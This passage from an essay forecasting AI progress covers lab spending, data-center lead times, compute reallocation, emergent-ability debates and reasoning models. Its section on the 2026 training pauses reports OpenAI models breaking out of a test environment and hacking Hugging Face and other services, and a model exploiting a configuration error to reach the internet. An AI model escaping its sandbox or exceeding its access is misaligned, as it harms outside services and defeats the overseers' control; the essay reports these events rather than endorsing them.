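| 2026, as planned in October | $720–740 billion | about 70% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion | 84% |

Both totals are approximate. The 2024 total is derived from Fitzgerald's 84%, and the 2025 total adds the 70% growth that Epoch AI estimated. Spending has nearly tripled in two years, which is very fast for companies of this size but much slower than the tenfold increase in one year that would have worried Christiano. The totals also include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

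Funding this spending has become harder. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $496.7 billion on fixed assets and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a tally on a Turkish financial site. A year earlier, the companies took in $144 billion more from operations than they invested. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares. *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Finance.ua article relaying a Financial Times report, adds that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their latest results.

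In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That may well be right for the next year or two. But while companies that spend their own earnings can keep to a plan through a bad quarter, those that depend on lenders and new shareholders may have to stop spending abruptly. Growth in spending could therefore become less smooth even if the technology doesn't change.

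### How fast companies can respond

Budgets can change within a quarter or two. In January 2026 the four companies' plans for the year came to a little over $640 billion, and by July they had risen to between $720 billion and $745 billion. Anthropic's compute spending rose faster. It was around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, reportedly about twice that in the second, and nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Over the longer run Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, and at that rate the same increase would have taken about ten months instead of six. The company's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, so it had both a reason to buy more compute and the money to do so.

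Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center, which draws as much power as roughly a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. The dates behind this figure are approximate, because Epoch AI takes the start of work from satellite images and building permits and infers the finish from evidence such as cooling equipment and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years, but the one-year figure is xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. Smaller sites can go up faster. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, although one to two years is more usual for a cluster.

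These delays smooth the growth of computing power. If companies reacted to an impressive new model by ordering a large batch of data centers on one day, with build times spread evenly from 1 to 3.6 years, none would open in the first year. About 40% would be running after two years, and the rest would open over the next 19 months. The record for the largest single site still rises in steps. According to Epoch AI, it was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025. Colossus 2 now holds the record at about 1.5 million.

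Power supply takes even longer to expand. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* cites an estimate of around five years for power plants larger than 3 gigawatts. It also describes how a government could avoid this wait by directing gas-fired plants already planned for other uses to a single cluster. Memory is one of the limits on chip supply. In Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, high-bandwidth memory accounted for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024. A shortage could explain that rise, but so could putting more memory on each chip.

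Other signs of scarcity are clearer. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the supply of compute still fell short of demand despite record spending. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers' buildings were not ready and capacity arrived late. So after a success, growth in the total supply of compute is likely to speed up gradually, over a year or more, however quickly the money arrives.

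### Moving compute a lab already has

A laboratory can get round these delays by taking chips from one use and giving them to another. Suppose a lab owns a million H100-equivalents and trains its largest model on 10% of them for three months. It then decides that the method works and gives the next run 50% of the chips for another three months. The second run gets five times the compute, which is one year of growth on the fivefold trend, without a single new chip. If the second run starts as soon as the first ends, its model arrives three months later. By the measure in the first section, compute has jumped by

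$$J = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75 \text{ years}.$$

On the logistic curves in the first section, that jump would raise a 10% success rate to 99% on the steepest curve (width 0.1), 53% on the middle one (width 0.3) and 18% on the shallowest (width 1). The lab can't repeat the jump, because going from 50% of its chips to all of them only doubles the compute, which equals about five months of growth at the trend rate.

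The starting share of 10% seems about right. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and much less to final training runs or to serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than the roughly $500 million it gives for Grok 4, and its $200 million illustration is lower still. These figures are between 4% and 10% of the $5 billion spent on research compute in 2024. But they are shares of a year's spending. A run that uses 10% of a year's compute in three months occupies 40% of the chips during that time, so the lab could multiply the chips on the run by at most 2.5. It would have to get the rest of the fivefold increase by training for longer.

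Outsiders know less about the other labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google as a whole owned about 5 million by then, and around half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. In mid-2025, before Meta made frontier AI a priority, it used about half its chips for frontier AI and half for its feeds and advertisements. Companies like these may be able to move many more chips to frontier AI, but they would have to turn away paying customers or make their main products worse.

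A lab can also rent a finished data center from a rival. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so this one contract may have increased its computing power by more than a quarter without changing the world supply. The compute available to one lab can change much faster than the world total, and it matters more for predicting what the next model can do.

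GPT-5 shows why chips alone may not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. During that time, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than the model before it. The company could probably have found the chips for a larger run, but it did not yet have the tested methods and practice tasks to use them well. This gives some support to Christiano's argument, because the experiments a lab needs before a big run also produce intermediate models.

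AI companies still have more computing power than their training runs use, and they could put the difference into larger runs. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that companies had kept building capacity while training runs stayed small, and that training compute "could come back with a vengeance". It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a year later, scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, four points above the company's own GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If OpenAI did use its spare computing power to train Astra, the index shows little sign of a jump in capability.

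### When the spare chips run out

Labs' computing power has grown faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

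Growth in compute will therefore probably fall below the fivefold trend. Slower growth need not stop progress, since the stock of chips keeps growing even under flat spending. In the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, the writer who is evidently Christiano similarly argued that investment becomes hard to scale quickly once it reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. But he added that companies may invest even faster than they do now if AI labor becomes much more valuable. SpaceX's plan already looks like an example of such faster investment. The company, which now owns xAI, intends to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, much of it in its Colossus data centers.

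### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also pause their use of computing power for training. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused part of its frontier training for two weeks while it tightened security, according to its *Path to Astra*. The pause covered reinforcement learning (RL) for the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

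In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused again, this time stopping both RL training and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that both resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

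These interruptions to the input were small. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows by about 5% in eleven days and 6% in two weeks. Holding a large run for six weeks delays growth of about a fifth. All of these amounts are smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's trend.

Whether a longer pause would lead to a jump in compute depends on what continues during it. Idle chip time can't be saved for later, but the stock of chips can keep growing as deliveries and construction continue. If a lab stops all large runs for a year while its stock quadruples, its next run will get four times the compute of the last one, assuming it uses the same share of the chips for the same length of time. That is slightly less than a year of growth on the fivefold trend, so there is no jump when the increase is measured in years of growth. But the lab will have skipped the models it would otherwise have trained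 in between, and its safety researchers will face a system trained with four times the compute of the last one they tested.

A true jump requires a further change, such as the same lab also raising the share from 10% to 50% to catch up. The next run then gets 20 times the compute, or nearly 1.9 years of trend growth in one year. The lab could have raised the share without pausing, but it has more reason to do so once it has fallen behind. Better methods can add to the effect if researchers keep improving them on small models during the pause and then apply a year of improvements to one large run. A pause that also slowed research and chip purchases would leave much less to put into the next run. If one lab paused while its rivals continued, the main effect would be to change which lab is ahead.

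OpenAI's releases after its pauses show no sign that a jump in capability had built up in the meantime. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at staying within the limits of what users had authorized. Spare compute would not have brought that release forward. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. That is a modest gain in score and a large reduction in cost. It is weak evidence about longer pauses, because the interruptions lasted only weeks and smaller-scale training continued during the first of them.

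## GPT-3 and the dispute over emergent abilities

If money and computing power grow fairly steadily, an abrupt gain in ability must come mainly from how ability responds to added compute. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute increases, and researchers understand this part of the relation well. But in 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, whose largest version could usually add three-digit numbers, while the next-largest almost never could. Researchers have since argued about whether such jumps are real or result from how people score the tests.

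### How prediction error falls with compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2, the correct token typically got a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

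Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 1.5 billion. With a well-chosen model size for each budget, the loss followed a power law in training compute $C$:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constant $C_c$ depends on the text and on how the developers split it into tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, a cut of about 11%. If compute grew fivefold a year, the loss would fall by about 8% a year. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, though they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

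Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind built that levelling-off into the formula. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes roughly $6ND$ FLOP, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter, according to Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. Hoffmann's team concluded that about 20 was best. To check, they trained a model called Chinchilla on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and Chinchilla performed better.

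The 20-to-1 rule has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that discrepancies of up to 15% in the reported model sizes made no meaningful difference to the rule. The fitted constants have held up less well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found that the published curve did not fit it adequately.

Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher was a one-off gain that needed no extra compute. Otherwise, both formulas describe steady, diminishing returns with no threshold.

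### GPT-3's sums

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. The largest had 175 billion parameters and the next had 13 billion, with about 13 times less training compute. To test arithmetic, the developers put some solved sums in the prompt and asked for the answer to a new one. Their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the 13-billion model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and every other operation less than 10% of the time. The scores of the largest model, which *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists, were much higher:

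| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 9.9% |

By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, 13 times the compute cuts the loss on ordinary text by only 12%. Yet the larger model was at least eight times as likely as the smaller one to get a three-digit addition right.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many cases of this kind. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Scores stay near chance as compute increases, then rise well above it.

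| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
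| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ |

The 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than one in ten three-digit sums right, but even a few percent is far above chance, because blind guessing almost never produces the right answer.

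Informed people can badly misjudge what more compute will do, as the word-meaning test shows. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when the prompt contained one example, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and was trained with about eight times as much compute, later passed the test.

The compute an ability needs is not fixed, however. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3, with nearly three times as many parameters, did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. The last row of the table shows a more extreme case, in which training a model to write out its intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at about 1/3,500 of the compute GPT-3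 needed to add four- or five-digit numbers from examples alone. So a new method can bring an ability within reach of models that companies have already trained, without any change in compute.

### The case that the leaps come from scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps come from the scoring rule. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token of the answer is right, and multiple-choice grading only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Under either rule, a model can improve for a long time without gaining a point.

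"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) compares two ways of scoring arithmetic answers from the four publicly available sizes of GPT-3, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose sharply. When the same answers were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size.

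They also asked the models many more questions. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance at both tasks.

They had no access to other developers' models, so they reanalysed published results from those models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked in BIG-Bench appeared under two of the 39 scoring rules in use, exact match and multiple-choice grade. For Google's LaMDA models, they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, and the leaps disappeared.

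The researchers even produced leaps on purpose, using small networks that compress and rebuild photographs. These networks get steadily better as they grow, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only images rebuilt to within a chosen error.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says, more cautiously, that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not rule out real ones in language models.

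### Tasks with many steps

The mathematics behind exact-match scoring applies to any task that fails if one step fails. If a task has $r$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $q$, given that the earlier ones were right, it completes the whole task with probability

$$P = q^r.$$

| Success per step, $q$ | Average steps right out of 10, with credit for each | Whole task right, 10 steps | Whole task right, 50 steps |
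|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 61% |

A score that gives credit for each step rises from 80% to 99%, while a score that counts only finished ten-step tasks rises from 11% to 90% for the same improvement. The slope of the second score is $rq^{r-1}$, where $q$ is the reliability per step and $r$ is the number of steps. With ten steps, an extra percentage point of reliability per step adds about 1.3 points to the score at $q = 0.8$ and about 9 points at $q = 0.99$. This effect matters a great deal for long tasks in practice.

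The formula is less able to explain why GPT-3's scores rose so steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of model size. GPT-3's compute was roughly proportional to its size, so the same assumption can be written with compute, as $(C_0/C)^a$. The chance of getting all $r$ tokens right is then

$$P = e^{-r\,(C_0/C)^a}.$$

For $P$ to rise from 10% to 90%, $r(C_0/C)^a$ has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of 22. That takes $22^{1/a}$ times as much compute, whatever the value of $r$. A longer answer therefore delays success until a larger scale, but the steepness of the rise on a logarithmic axis depends only on $a$. With $a = 1$, the rise takes 22 times as much compute, or about two years if compute grows fivefold a year. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for ordinary text, 0.05, it would take about 27 orders of magnitude more compute.

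GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% with 13 times the compute, so $a$ must have been at least 0.9. The model's arithmetic improved far faster than its general text prediction, with $-\ln P$ falling more than tenfold while the loss on ordinary text fell by an eighth. All-or-nothing scoring can't account for this difference, because taking the logarithm of $P$ turns the product of the steps' probabilities into a sum. The calculation treats all the addition problems as equally hard, which is only roughly true.

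Wei and colleagues' own measurements fit this. On three BIG-Bench tasks, including a variant of arithmetic, the loss improved even among small models that scored near zero, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the size where the score began to rise sharply. This does not show a discontinuity, since Schaeffer and colleagues could fairly answer that a steep improvement can be continuous. They also had no GPT-3 model to test between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap.

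Their assumption that tokens succeed or fail independently, which they admit is false, also matters. GPT-3's 80.4% on three-digit addition implies 93% reliability per digit if each digit is a step. At that rate it would have got 75% of four-digit sums and 70% of five-digit sums right, but it got only 25.5% and 9.3%. Reliability per digit fell as the sums got longer, so a forecaster who assumed a fixed per-digit reliability $q$ would have been far too optimistic about longer sums.

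Later models still make mistakes that affect several digits at once. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several 2025 models on long additions without tools and found that most got a noticeable share wrong at 20 digits. Mistakes in carrying and lining up the digits accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model that lines up two numbers wrongly gets most of the answer wrong, however well it adds single digits.

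### When partial credit is worth nothing

On some tasks, an all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, so a sharp rise in it is a sharp rise in usefulness. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, even though the number is nearly right by edit distance. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study on whether people judge results in this all-or-nothing way.

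Christiano's argument requires that nearly complete work be useful, which depends on how much effort it takes to find and fix the mistakes. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, getting nine steps out of ten right is worth almost nothing, and the work becomes valuable only as $q$ approaches 1.

The smoother measures still help forecasters. Someone who had watched $q$ rise from 0.8 to 0.9 could expect the success rate on ten-step tasks to climb steeply soon, although it was still only 35%.

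Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because there is no chain of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that grows smoothly with scale, $z = a\log s + b$. The model answers a question correctly once $z$ exceeds a cut-off, so that question flips from wrong to right at a particular scale. But the score on a test of several hundred questions jumps only if many of them flip at about the same scale. Otherwise it rises steadily, like a total over many tasks with scattered midpoints. The scoring rule alone would therefore not explain a sharp rise on a broad exam such as MMLU.

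*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether sudden leaps in ability disappear under continuous scores, using MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval. It followed models through training and measured their accuracy, the probability they gave to the right answer, and their Brier score. All three began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is good evidence that continuous scores don't always remove the leap, at least on these two exams.

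*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues counted leaps. Their measure, taken from BIG-Bench, divides the total gain by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the measure gives 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent, though most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a leap. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench's tasks, metrics and model families can be combined in so many ways that a few combinations would look abrupt by luck.

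### Abrupt changes during training

Some changes inside networks are sudden even on a continuous measure. An induction head is a small mechanism in a Transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will come next as before. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that these heads form within a short period early in training, when the model also becomes much better at using earlier text and its loss curve shows a bump.

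Grokking is a long delay between learning the training examples and learning the rule behind them. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in small networks that learned tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A network soon got every training example right but got new ones right only after far more training. Zhao and Ren explain that training often includes a penalty on large parameter values, which favors a general rule over memorized answers if the rule fits the examples with smaller values. Finding the rule can still take a long time. Neel Nanda and colleagues later examined the inner workings of such a network and found that the mechanism for the general rule had been growing steadily well before its accuracy on new examples improved.

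Neither finding shows that ability jumps from one generation of models to the next. Both come from following a single model through training, whereas the GPT-3 arithmetic results compare finished models of different sizes. Small Transformers also form induction heads, so induction heads can't be the reason the 175-billion-parameter model could add and the 13-billion-parameter model could not. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also followed training, and found that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at the same time.

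These findings do show that total error can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. In a simple model by Zhao and Ren, a network learns a pattern the first time it appears in the training data. If a pattern has a small probability $\pi$ of appearing in each training example, the chance that it has appeared after $D$ examples is about $1 - e^{-D\pi}$. This chance rises from 10% to 90% as the data grows 22-fold. The network tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, and if the patterns' frequency and importance follow power laws, the total error also falls as a power law with no visible steps. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with every skill appearing suddenly, and is little help in predicting when a particular skill will appear.

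Chance can also affect whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and tested them on longer additions than those they had practised. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure of error. If extra scale mainly improves the odds of landing in the better cluster, the average over many training runs will rise smoothly while each run either succeeds or fails. A company that trains its largest model only once would not see that average. The experiments used small models, though, and nobody knows how much chance affects models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

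### Forecasting a score before training

Developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described an encouraging early attempt. The company closely predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its score on a programming test from runs that used at most a thousandth. But the report also described a reasoning test on which scores had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

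A common way to forecast test scores is to predict the loss from compute, then the score from the loss. The second step is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined 46 tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Scores generally rise as loss falls, but the relation isn't always linear, even after a suitable transformation, and some scores get worse with scale before they improve.

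Predicting models' scores from compute was still difficult in 2026. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers train all the models in the same controlled way, but that the trend frequently breaks when the models come from different developers with different data and methods. It tracks the best score attainable at a given amount of compute instead of the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews more elaborate formulas and attempts to predict scores from the probability of the right answer, and still calls reliable prediction a challenge.

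So forecasters can predict with some confidence how much lower the next pretrained model's loss will be, but with much less confidence which new tasks it will manage. They also have to allow for what developers do after pretraining. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its maximal setting. Pretraining compute does not explain that difference, because the developers did not pretrain a larger model for the second result.

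## The first reasoning models in 2024

GPT-5 multiplied far better at its maximal setting because of OpenAI's work after pretraining and because it spent more compute on each answer. Developers had been improving pretrained models in both ways for years. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much such improvements helped. Nine months later, OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", and the best AI systems began to improve more than twice as fast.

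### What a finished model can still gain

Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator or asking it to reason step by step. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a knowledge test are hard to compare, so they converted each gain into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$, and a technique raises its score to $p^*$. If a model without the technique would need compute $C'$ to score $p^*$, the compute-equivalent gain is

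$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so a compute-equivalent gain of 5 matches one year of growth. In general, it matches

$$T = \frac{\ln \text{CEG}}{\ln 5}\ \text{years},$$

which comes to 1.4 years for a gain of 10 and two years for a gain of 25.

Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on a small set of examples, until it could judge solutions to school maths problems. A 6-billion-parameter version that wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the judge rated highest beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered directly. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain on that test was equivalent to more than two years of compute growth. Training the judge took 0.05% of the pretraining compute, but each answer took 200 times as much compute.

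The techniques fall into five types, and most of those with an estimate had a gain above 5:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Years of compute growth | One-off cost (share of pretraining compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, which can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | over 1.9 | 0.1% | unchanged |
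| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | about 9 on several tests | 1.4 | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding, a program that steers the model | LATS, an agent that explores several lines of action | over 10 on a programming test | over 1.4 | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | The judge of 100 maths solutions | over 26 | over 2 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on harder maths | 1 and over 2.6 | 10% | unchanged |

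These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and often they could set only a lower bound because a small model with the technique had beaten a large one without it. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning was inflated because Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is. Data from newer models gave smaller gains. Researchers also tend to report the tests on which their technique does best. Where extra compute barely helps, the ratio loses its meaning. On one maths test, a simple extrapolation put the gain from cleaned data and majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers) at 1.2 million times the compute, or almost nine years of compute growth. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

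Still, a lab can apply such a technique to a model it has already trained. If it did so a month after release, a compute-equivalent gain of 25 would be a jump of nearly two years on that test. Few techniques would produce a jump of that size in overall ability, because most help with only some tasks. Toolformer had a compute-equivalent gain of 7 on general question answering but none on translation, even though it could call a translation program.

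Davidson and colleagues thought majority voting and picking the best of many answers might be "one time gains", because there may not be much better ways to choose among answers. They expected tools, training data and agent programs to keep improving. They also suspected that the combined gain from several techniques would be less than the product of their separate gains.

The review already covered several ingredients of o1. One team had improved models by fine-tuning them on their own chains of reasoning. Another had models write programming puzzles and solutions, checked the solutions by running the code, and fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. This improved scores on a programming test more than a 22-fold increase in training compute would have.

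### How OpenAI made o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. Before it replies, o1 writes out a chain of thought, a text in which it works towards an answer. Prompting had produced such texts since 2022, but OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason well in them. OpenAI did not publish its algorithm. The careers charity 80,000 Hours describes the general method, in which the model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever it did in its successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and change its approach when the current one was failing.

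The announcement compared o1 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The percentages are for a single answer to each question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a competition for strong US school pupils in maths | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
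| MMLU exam questions | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, Elo rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The older techniques still improved these results. o1's score on the AIME rose to 83% when it submitted the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

OpenAI also published charts showing that o1's AIME score rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning and with the logarithm of inference compute, the compute a trained model uses when it answers. OpenAI did not say how much compute either chart covered. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* stresses that o1 did not need much more training compute than GPT-4o and credits a "major algorithmic innovation".

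The improvement was uneven. People who compared anonymous answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, found only modest scores and asked why o1 did so much better on other tests.

### A step and a steeper slope

A single test can't show whether AI ability as a whole sped up, so researchers look at the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks when it came out. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where pupils sit different exams. In the version that Epoch AI uses for a similar index of maths ability, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

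$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all three together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as the tests overlap. Epoch AI fixes the scale of the capabilities index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

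The frontier of the index consists of models that set a record when they came out. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the reasoning models on the frontier and to the earlier kinds of model, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier models.

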